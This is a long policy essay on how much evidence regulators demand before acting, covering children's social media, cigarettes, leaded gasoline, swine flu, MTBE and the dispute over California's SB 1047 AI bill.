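Suppose social media lowers the wellbeing of one child in 20 by a full standard deviation, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to the bottom sixth, and does nothing to the other 19. The average effect is then 0.05 standard deviations. A randomised trial would need about 12,500 children to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If another child in 20 gained as much as the first lost, the average effect would be zero, and comparing averages alone would reveal neither the harm nor the benefit.

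Social media seems to make some adolescents feel better and others worse. Ine Beyens and colleagues in the Netherlands questioned 63 adolescents six times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46 per cent tended to feel better, 10 per cent felt worse and the rest felt no different. The study measured passing moods in a small group, so its percentages can't be applied to illness.

Case reports show how bad the worst outcomes can be. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, saw large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm before she died in 2017. In 2022 a coroner concluded that it had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". This finding is consistent with social media having a small or zero average effect on children. But one death cannot show whether keeping all children off social media would be better than removing the material.

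### Two official readings of 2023

In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people. He cited research in which adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on social media had "double the risk of depression and anxiety" (The Week, *Social media ban*). His office concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether social media was safe enough for children (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*).

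In December 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advises the American government, reviewed much the same research. It found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media causes changes in adolescent health at the population level.

The two conclusions are compatible because Murthy and the committee differed mainly over who should bear the burden of proof. Murthy wanted companies to show that their products were safe, as makers of medicines must, and companies had not done so. The committee asked whether critics had proved harm across the population, which they had not.

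Their recommendations were more alike than the headlines suggested. Both wanted companies to give researchers more data and wanted standards for how platforms treat children. The committee did not recommend an age ban. In June 2024 Murthy went further and asked Congress to require warning labels, arguing that one cannot wait for perfect information in an emergency. A warning is a mild measure, but Congress required one on cigarettes in 1965 only after several expert groups had agreed that smoking caused disease.

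### Haidt's case for acting now

Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) did more than any study to put age limits on the political agenda. He argues that smartphones and social media changed childhood between about 2010 and 2015, just as teenage depression began to rise. In a large American government survey, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year went from 8 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2021. He wants no smartphones before about 14, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play.

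He also argues that parents and legislators should use the civil courts' standard of proof, more likely than not, and that his critics insist on something closer to the criminal standard. He adds that his reforms cost little and can be reversed, so not much would be lost if he is wrong.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that science does not support his central claim. Researchers have looked for large effects for years, she wrote, and have mostly found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Young people who already have mental health problems use social media more than their peers, and in different ways. She fears that blaming phones will distract governments from other causes of distress, including poverty, violence and a shortage of care.

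The experiments support Odgers on the size of the effect. If the shape of the distribution stayed the same, average mental health would have to worsen by about 0.56 standard deviations for the share of depressed teenagers to rise from 8 to 20 per cent. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would account for less than a fifth of that decline.

Haidt's best answer is that these experiments measure the effect of quitting alone, which makes a teenager lose touch with friends who are still online. That wouldn't happen if a whole class quit together. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found some evidence for this when they asked American college students how much money they would accept to give up TikTok for four weeks. Users wanted $59 on average to quit alone, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college to quit, themselves included. Many people therefore use a product they would prefer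 didn't exist. This supports a common rule over leaving the decision to each family, but the study didn't measure depression, and the students were adults.

Some of Haidt's proposals also have greater downsides than others. A school can easily reverse a ban on phones in class. A national age limit takes accounts away from children who benefit from them, such as those with few friends nearby, and may require adults to prove their age too. It therefore needs better evidence than the classroom ban, though perhaps not proof that social media causes harm across the whole population.

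### Eight days in Parliament

The Australian government introduced the *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024* on 21 November 2024 (Parliament of Australia, 2024), and Parliament passed it eight days later with support from both main parties. A Senate committee had less than a week to examine it. According to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, almost everyone who made a submission complained about the short consultation, and the committee wrote its summary before it had a transcript of its own hearing.

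The Australian government relied heavily on evidence of exposure to harmful content and of public opinion. Its *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024 second reading speech* (2024) reported that almost two-thirds of 14- to 17-year-olds had seen extremely harmful content online. It also cited a survey of more than 21,000 people in New South Wales, in which 87 per cent supported a minimum age. The first figure doesn't measure how many children the content harmed, and the second measures only support for a minimum age. Nobody could show that a minimum age would work, because no country had tried one on this scale.

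Fraser and Griffiths told members in the parliamentary library's briefing, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, that research suggested social media had both benefits and risks, which differed from child to child. A separate parliamentary inquiry had just finished months of work on social media without recommending an age ban.

More than 140 academics, other experts and organisations had already signed an *Open letter regarding proposed social media bans for children* (2024), which called a ban too blunt an instrument. Most did not deny the danger. Faith Gordon, who helped write the letter, told ANU Reporter in *Experts say social media ban a blunt instrument* that the risks were well documented but that children also find information and friends online. The signatories wanted rules on how platforms are designed. According to the University of Sydney's *To age-gate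 or not to age-gate*, critics also accused the government of listening to a few outspoken foreign commentators over specialists in the field.

There was moderate evidence that social media harmed some children, particularly younger ones, but very little evidence about whether a ban would help. ChildFund Australia's *Experts call for greater scrutiny of government's 'rushed' social media ban* therefore goes too far in calling the ban "unsupported by evidence". Parliament partly allowed for the uncertainty about the ban's effects by requiring an independent review within two years of its start, but unlike the SEC's first circuit breakers, the law doesn't expire if the ban fails.

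### The first year of the age limit

Australia's law took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube must take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still watch anything that platforms show to people without accounts.

Under Australia's social media ban, platforms removed, deactivated or restricted roughly 4.7 million accounts within about three months, according to Social Media Today. Meta alone counted 1,536,000 on Facebook and Instagram in The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). These figures don't show how many children have left social media, because a child can have several accounts, forget some of them and open new ones.

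For *Early days, early insights* (2026), Australia's eSafety Commissioner surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the country's social media ban for under-16s began and about three months afterwards. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the share using social media with or without an account fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Half the children who still had accounts said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age.

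Barnes and colleagues used a different method on a smaller group of 408 adolescents. They compared those just under 16, whom the law covers, with those just over 16, who should be similar in other ways, and found no clear break in social media use at that age. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the researchers designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points and could easily have missed one of 10 or 15. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. These changes could be an early effect of the law, or chance in a small group of volunteers.

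Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing to the eSafety Commissioner's researchers. This provides almost no evidence about whether social media is harmful. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than most experiments suggest, a 10-percentage-point fall in account ownership would raise average wellbeing by only 0.02 standard deviations, which a survey of 803 children could not detect.

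Early on, the share of children who said that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74 per cent, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. Haidt would hope to see these changes if one child's use depends on everyone else's. But the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. Children who hide their use may be less likely to ask for help when something goes wrong.

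The government blames the platforms and plans to double the maximum fine, and the regulator is investigating five of them. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the High Court began a two-day hearing of two challenges to the law, one brought by a rights group and the other by the online forum Reddit. Both challengers argue, among other things, that the law restricts political communication.

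Other governments did not wait for Australia's results. The French National Assembly has voted for a minimum age of 15, and in June 2026 Britain announced an under-16 limit. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are preparing similar laws. Britain has learned from Australia's difficulties, since it intends to require "highly effective" age checks instead of reasonable steps, according to GMX. Stricter checks may improve compliance, but evidence that compliance makes children healthier is still missing.

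### Why American courts ask for causation

Unlike Australian legislators, American legislators must comply with the First Amendment, which protects most speech to and by children. If a court finds that a law restricts speech because of its content, it applies "strict scrutiny", which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

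The Supreme Court applied this standard to scientific evidence in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, relying on psychologists who had found links between such games and aggression. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link, but argued that legislators could make a reasonable prediction from competing studies. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected this argument because California bore the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". He wrote that the studies showed correlation, and that the effects were small and no different from those of cartoons.

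The ruling in *Brown* is close to the reverse of *Ethyl*, where judges let the EPA restrict leaded gasoline on suggestive evidence of a significant risk. The courts treated evidence differently because wrongly restricting speech takes away a constitutional right, and a refiner has no such right to put lead in gasoline. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in *Brown* because he thought judges should defer to elected legislators when experts disagree.

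NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has relied on *Brown* to challenge a series of state laws. In September 2024, a federal judge blocked a Utah law that required age checks and limited features such as autoplay on minors' accounts. He held that Utah had not established a clear causal relationship between social media and poor mental health. Murthy's advisory was not enough, because a statement that social media's safety is unproven is not evidence that it causes harm. Judges also blocked laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent.

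The Supreme Court loosened the requirement for sexual material harmful to minors in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was such material. By six votes to three, the court applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Texas did not have to prove that pornography causes psychological damage. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see this material, so the law burdened only adults, and only incidentally.

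Most of what children see on social media is speech they have a right to see, so *Paxton* doesn't settle the matter. Lower courts have disagreed. In November 2025 a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for under-14s while a lawsuit continued. Two of the three judges thought the law targeted addictive features rather than content and would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. The amount of evidence a state needs may therefore depend less on what researchers find than on whether judges see a social media account as speech or as a product with a dangerous design.

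### What the juries decided

Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers for injured children base their claims on product features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Common Dreams welcomed the verdict as the second such defeat in two days in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that the companies appealed in July.

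In a California negligence case, a plaintiff must show that, more likely than not, the company was careless and its carelessness was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the main cause. The jury did not have to find that social media harms most children or explains the national rise in depression, so its finding about one woman is compatible with the National Academies committee's conclusion about the population.

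The verdict the day before came in New Mexico's consumer protection lawsuit against Meta. The question was whether the company had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, including in what it told the public about children's safety. A state can prove deception from a company's own documents, without a study of mental health.

Lawsuits also uncover evidence that researchers cannot get. Court filings made public in November 2025 describe an internal Facebook experiment from 2020, in which people who stopped using the service for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta buried the result, while Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. One week-long trial would not have settled the question, but outsiders could have judged its quality if the company had published it. The tobacco companies' internal documents also came out largely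 through lawsuits, decades after they were written.

### Standards of proof and the lag

| | Australia's age limit (2024) | US state limits under strict scrutiny | Los Angeles trial (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove what | The government, that children faced enough danger to persuade Parliament | The state, that social media causes the harm and the law is necessary | One user, that the companies' carelessness harmed her |
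| Kind of evidence | Exposure figures, opinion surveys, mostly observational research | Direct evidence of causation | Medical and expert testimony, company documents |
| Degree of certainty | No fixed level | Very high; correlation is not enough | More likely than not |
| Measure | No accounts for under-16s | Age checks, parental consent, limits on features | Damages |

Paediatricians were warning about "Facebook depression" by 2011, but with little evidence. November 2017 is a better date for the first credible warning. That month, Twenge and three colleagues linked screen use to depression, using data from two large American surveys that other researchers could reanalyse, as Orben and Przybylski did. The US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued the first official finding of a serious risk in May 2023.

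The first binding measure came less than six years after the warning. From August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing. Australia's age limit, the first national one, came about eight years after the warning. That was roughly half the lag for cigarette labels, although the evidence was much weaker and an age limit is a far stronger measure than a label on a pack.

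## Do governments usually wait too long?

In the four cases so far, the first binding measure came between 16 months and more than 48 years after the first credible warning.

| | Cigarettes | Leaded gasoline | Algorithmic trading | Children's social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | September 1950 | May 1925 | February 2009 | November 2017 |
| First official finding | July 1957 | November 1973 | January 2010 | May 2023 |
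| First binding measure | January 1966 | November 1973 | June 2010 | August 2023 |
| Lag | 15 years | 48½ years | 16 months | Just under 6 years |
| Who bore the burden | Those who alleged harm | Critics of the fuel, then the EPA | The exchanges and the SEC | Legislators, who then made platforms assess their own risks |
| Evidence | Case-control and cohort studies | Calculations, population studies, small experiments | One crash, recorded trade by trade | Mostly observational studies |
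| Measure | A warning on the pack | A cut of about three-quarters in lead content | A five-minute pause, on trial | Risk assessment and reduction |

The first three columns use American measures, but the first binding measure on social media was European. An American-only count for social media would have to rely on state laws, and judges have blocked several of them.

The starting dates are the most open to dispute, and other reasonable choices change the lags a great deal:

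| | A shorter count | A longer count |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 8½ years, from the official finding of 1957 | 26 years, from Müller's German study of 1939 |
| Leaded gasoline | 8 years, from Patterson's work of 1965 | 51 years, from Clark's private warning of 1922 |
| Algorithmic trading | 35 days, from the flash crash | Over 22 years, from the crash of October 1987 |
| Children's social media | 3 months, from the Surgeon General's advisory | 12 years, from talk of "Facebook depression" in 2011 |

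The 1987 date is the least convincing of these, because regulators responded to that crash with market-wide circuit breakers a year later. The end dates are also later if only stronger measures count. Australia's age limit took eight years, and the FDA waited almost 59 years for authority over cigarettes. Either way, regulators acted faster on trading than on cigarettes or lead.

### Why the lags differ

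Trading differs from the other three cases in almost every way that might matter. The harm was sudden and obvious, the SEC already had power over the exchanges, the exchanges wanted a rule, and the first measure was mild. Any of these could explain why regulation came quickly, and four cases are too few to show which one did. Comparisons within a single case are more useful because more of the circumstances stay the same.

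Leaded gasoline is the best evidence that governments respond faster to sudden harm. After refinery workers died in October 1924, some cities and states banned the fuel before the end of the year. The same lead additive, sold by the same companies, also slowly poisoned the public, but the federal government did not limit it for almost half a century.

The history of leaded gasoline also suggests that legal authority matters. No federal body could restrict it in 1925, but the EPA issued limits three years after Congress gave it the power to do so, although there was still no proof that lead from exhaust was making the public ill. However, Congress granted that power when public concern about pollution was growing, and that concern might have led to limits even without it. Legal authority was also not enough to secure strong rules on cigarette advertising. The Federal Trade Commission used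 its authority to issue a rule in 1964, but Congress replaced it with a weaker one.

How easily a harm can be traced to its cause explains less than one might expect about how quickly governments act. The SEC approved circuit breakers while the cause of the crash was still unknown. The American government had attributed lung cancer to smoking by 1957 but took more than eight years after that to require a warning label on cigarettes.

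A cheap substitute should make it easier for governments to act, but these cases provide little evidence either way. Critics of leaded gasoline named alternatives in 1925, but a conference that year ended without examining them. By 1973 carmakers needed unleaded fuel for their catalytic converters, so part of the industry supported the regulator.

Opposition organised by tobacco companies slowed the rules on cigarettes, but the same companies failed to stop early limits on smoking in public places, which rested on much weaker evidence. A measure's severity also affects how much opposition it meets. Brokers largely accepted the SEC's order checks, while trading firms fought a CFTC proposal that included similar checks but also required access to their source code.

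For cigarettes, the mildest measure, a label, came first, and authority to regulate the product came last. This pattern does not hold across cases, since Australia's age limit was much stricter than a label but came sooner.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Cigarettes and leaded gasoline are famous cases because the warnings about them proved right, so they are a poor sample of how governments treat warnings in general. Suppose scientists raise 50 alarms, 10 of them about real dangers, and a government acts promptly on 7 of the real dangers and 8 of the 40 false alarms. A historian who collects disasters will find the 3 dangers it missed and may conclude that the government always acts late. The historian will overlook the 7 dangers it dealt with in time, because they did little damage, and the 32 false alarms it rightly ignored, because nothing came of them.

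False alarms are also harder to recognise than missed harms. If a harmful product stays in use, researchers can count the people it continues to harm, but a ban ends exposure to the product and so removes much of the evidence that might have shown it was safe.

This bias appears in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a well-known collection of such histories that includes Needleman and Gee's chapter on lead. By the agency's own count, only 5 of the book's 34 case studies describe precautionary action. An earlier volume, from 2001, contained only missed harms. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but found none of them suitable.

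### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

To fill this gap, the agency published *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases where someone claimed regulators had overreacted. They found 88, most of them in four publications.

They accepted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators must have taken measures against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", which they put at 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national agencies, then on journal articles. Counting the entries in their full list gives these totals:

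| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were all American:

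- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture planned for extra corn because it expected a plant disease, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest again. The disease came back but did far less damage, probably because of the weather.
- From 1977 saccharin, a sweetener, carried a warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think that it does not have this effect in people.
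- The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and was slow to approve other uses. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers.
- In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a product. Hansen and Tickner still conclude that the "fear of false positives is misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms.

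Their figures can't support that conclusion. Four in 88 is the share of complaints they accepted, which doesn't measure how often precautionary measures turn out to be mistaken. Measuring that would have required a sample of precautionary measures, including successful ones. Even within their list, the share of false alarms depends on how the unresolved cases are counted. Among the cases classed as either real risks or false alarms, 4 of 32, or one in eight, were false alarms. Another 32 risks were uncertain, and if all of them proved unreal, there could be as many as 36 false alarms.

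The coding is open to dispute too. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) published the original version of the review as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In the same journal, Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as established causes. For instance, they counted the danger of dioxin as real partly because regulators had assumed that children would swallow contaminated soil. Criteria like these could classify a nonexistent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try.

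Their definition also leaves out some serious mistakes. A regulator can spend far too much on a risk that is real but small. The economist Kip Viscusi finds that many American rules cost an inordinate amount for each life they save. Acid rain counts as a real risk on the list because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, but that damage doesn't show how much it was worth spending to prevent it. Bendectin, the morning-sickness drug that left the market and was later cleared, appears under "no regulator acted", even though pregnant women lost access to it.

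Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms are rare partly because regulators try so hard to avoid them. An agency that acknowledges a danger faces demands to act and legal challenges from the industry. If they are right, the small number of false alarms partly reflects how much evidence regulators require, and requiring less would produce more false alarms. The review is much better evidence for the narrower claim that people often call a warning false when the risk is real or still uncertain.

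Nobody can therefore say what share of warnings governments answer too late. But we can judge a particular delay without hindsight by looking at what officials did while they waited. The Public Health Service never carried out the long-term research on lead that its own committee had requested in 1926. Skipping this research would have been a mistake even if lead had turned out to be harmless. The American government had much less excuse for waiting on cigarettes after 1957, because by then it had accepted the danger and a label would have cost little.

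### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which had killed at least 40 million people. Blood tests showed it had spread to more than 200 recruits. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

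The plan relied on forecasts made from very few data points. Some scientists had inferred from epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 that a major one came every eleven years. Others thought dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, which also pointed to the late 1970s. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study written for the health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) put specialists' overconfidence in theories "spun from meagre evidence" first among the features of the decision.

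Vaccination began on 1 October and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. Officials suspended it on 16 December because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and is sometimes fatal. According to the CDC's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccines*, the vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it, which works out to about 450 cases. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme and paid another $83 million in compensation.

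David Sencer recommended the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme as director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, and lost his job over it. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to do too little. There is some support for this in the toll of the 1968 pandemic, which killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion, almost 29 times what Congress provided for the vaccine. Even a fairly small chance of another pandemic could have justified preparing for one.

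This is a better defence of making the vaccine than of injecting it. Manufacturers had to decide quickly, because they grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, but that deadline applied only to production. One member of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Sencer feared that a stockpile would reach people too late, as had largely happened in 1957, when doctors gave only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. Even so, the government could have waited months before committing itself to vaccinating everyone, and Neustadt and Fineberg criticise it for not preparing to reconsider. Sencer and Millar themselves accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate".

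### MTBE

Refiners began adding MTBE (methyl tertiary-butyl ether) to American gasoline in 1979 because, like lead, it prevents engine knock. It dissolves easily in water and breaks down slowly, so when a filling station's underground tank leaks, MTBE travels further than the other ingredients of gasoline. Some people can taste or smell it at two parts per billion. It causes cancer in rats and mice, but its effect on people is uncertain. Santa Monica, California, discovered MTBE in its wells in 1995 and eventually closed wells that had supplied more than half the city's drinking water. By 2005, California and 24 other states had moved to limit or phase out the additive, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

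The cleanup cost is disputed. The American Water Works Association (2005), which represents water suppliers, estimated at least $50 billion, and up to $85 billion if even the people most sensitive to the smell must be unable to detect it in their water. A study for the oil industry, reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Study* (2005), put the unfunded cost below $1.5 billion. Both groups had money at stake, and the industry's figure is lower partly because it excludes costs the responsible companies would cover.

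In *MTBE*, a history that draws heavily on documents from a lawsuit against oil companies, McGarity rejects the view that regulators simply replaced one pollutant, lead, with another, MTBE. When the EPA limited lead in gasoline in 1973, it considered what refiners would use instead, and expected them to add more of certain hydrocarbons already present in gasoline. The American industry had not yet identified MTBE as a substitute. By about 2000, less than 5 per cent of MTBE production went to preventing knock, the job lead had done. McGarity adds that children were better off without lead, even taking the harm from MTBE into account.

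Most of the rest of the MTBE went into cleaner-burning fuel, so a 1990 law is the better example of a mistaken action. To reduce smog, Congress required gasoline in the most polluted cities to contain at least 2 per cent oxygen by weight, and MTBE was a cheap way to supply it. McGarity found no mention of groundwater in the congressional debates, although MTBE had turned up in leaks ten years earlier. The law caused only part of the problem, since oil companies had started selling similar blends before it passed.

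MTBE was also a missed harm. The EPA approved it in 1979 after considering only whether it would damage cars' emission controls, the only effect the law required it to consider. In 1986 an EPA official raised the risk to groundwater at a meeting with the industry, and said about 30 per cent of more than 700,000 petroleum tanks leaked. ARCO, the main producer, insisted there was little cause for concern. The 1988 testing agreement dealt mainly with breathing MTBE and required no environmental tests. A study of how MTBE behaved in groundwater could have prevented both mistakes by giving the EPA grounds to restrict it and Congress a reason to write the oxygen rule differently.

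### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that governments try too hard to prevent harm in advance. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means recovering from damage and learning from it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that resilience is usually better.

One reason to wait is that nobody knows which dangers will materialise. Suppose ten dangers look equally likely and exactly one is real. If preventing each costs $10 million, preventing them all costs $100 million. A general capacity to respond, such as hospitals and emergency funds, might handle whichever one occurs for $40 million. Prevention is cheaper only if someone can narrow the list to three or fewer, or if the damage would be beyond repair.

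Wildavsky also argued that taking risks helps people discover safer methods and makes societies richer and therefore healthier. Martin Katzman, in the Cato Institute's review of *Searching for Safety*, agreed with most of this but doubted that extra wealth always improves health in countries that are already rich. He pointed out that people in Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada.

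The swine flu programme shows the weakness of prediction and the value of resilience, because monitoring for side effects allowed officials to stop it within weeks. A circuit breaker is also a resilient measure, since it limits damage without anyone having to predict what will go wrong.

But resilience works only if people notice the damage in time and can repair it. Leaded gasoline was on sale for more than 50 years before researchers measured its effect on children's intelligence, and removing the lead did not restore what those children had lost. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so by the time the deaths are obvious, many more people have smoked for years.

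Wildavsky accepted part of this objection. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978, *The Prophylactic Presidency*) wrote that if a slight error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover". He didn't think most technologies were like this. In a letter dated four days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979, *Trial Without Error*) denied that the accident refuted his view that avoiding all risk is the greatest risk. The accident was a fairly easy test of that view, because the plant's containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

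The possibility of permanent harm isn't enough to decide when to act, because people can imagine almost any new technology causing it. Refusing a technology can also do permanent harm, as when patients die before a new medicine reaches them. Officials therefore need some evidence that the mechanism behind a feared harm is real, but waiting for the harm itself would defeat the purpose. Katzman notes that prevention works best with familiar technologies, whose failures people can predict. When a technology is unfamiliar and might do permanent damage, people can neither predict its failures well nor count on recovering from them.

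Wildavsky's own record shows how hard it is to tell these dangers from others. Hansen and Tickner list his 1995 book among the works that treated global warming as a false alarm. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted since then will stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

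## How much evidence do the parties to the AI debate ask for?

Almost everyone in the AI debate says policy should follow the evidence. A 2024 California bill forced them to be more specific because it aimed to prevent disasters that had never happened.

### The veto of SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 covered AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), the bill would have required developers to publish how they prevent large-scale harm and when they would shut a model down. It would also have made them liable for catastrophic harm, banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of it, and created a state board to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

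Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, argued against the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, but said discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. Her better argument was that the bill's legal duties depended on standards and evaluations that nobody had developed yet, so a developer could not have known whether it was complying. She was asking for evidence that the measure would work, which was also the weakest part of the case for Australia's age limit on social media.

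Lofgren and seven other Californian Democrats in Congress then asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. An industry coalition also asked for a veto. Its letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), called the harms "entirely theoretical".

Supporters thought the bill required so little that it didn't need such strong evidence. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* and pointed out that developers would not need a licence. Another supporter, in *Setting the Record Straight*, told the House Democrats that society should not wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it. That is true, but Lofgren had asked for usable tests, a lower standard than perfect information.

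Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He also objected to selecting models by their cost, because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as an expensive one, and a large model would face strict rules even when people used it for basic tasks.

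These are fair criticisms of a cost threshold, but lawmakers can cover the most expensive models first and add others later. Newsom also didn't say what the analysis would have to find before he would sign a bill. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

The two sides also understood the bill differently. Supporters saw it as a duty to write and follow a safety plan. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, told Roll Call that developers could be liable for harm done with versions of their models that other people had modified. If fear of this liability had stopped companies from publishing their models, the bill would have been far more severe than its supporters described, and would have needed better evidence to justify it.

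### Marginal risk first

The venture capitalist Martin Casado (2024) argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who try to make a biological weapon would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and that an AI model raises this to 3 in 1,000. The model's marginal risk is the difference, 2 in 1,000. If the model left the figure at 1 in 1,000, restricting it would prevent no attacks and would still deprive other people of its benefits. This is a good reason to ask about marginal risk, and many people who favour regulation do too.

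Casado supports his case with two apparent false alarms. Many people called GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, too dangerous to release, but by 2024 much more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security. People also feared that fake videos would sway the 2024 US presidential election, but he found no meaningful example. Both cases are useful because people tend to remember only the warnings that came true. But they are weak evidence about later, more capable models, and the claim about security is now much less convincing. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

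A rule of this kind also has trouble with gradual change. If each new model is compared with the tools already available and raises an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, no single release looks important, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was. Judge Wright faced the same problem in *Ethyl*, where lead came from many sources. The comparison has to use a fixed baseline, such as the tools that existed before language models.

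The demand for evidence also lets companies control much of the evidence, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. If the government bears the burden of proof, a company that refuses access makes regulation less likely.

"I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," Casado said in an interview with Fortune (2024), adding that he should not be the one driving the conversation. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has kept to his position. Its *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* argues that existing law should apply when people misuse AI, and that any new laws should clearly define the marginal risks they address.

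### Strong evidence for strong measures

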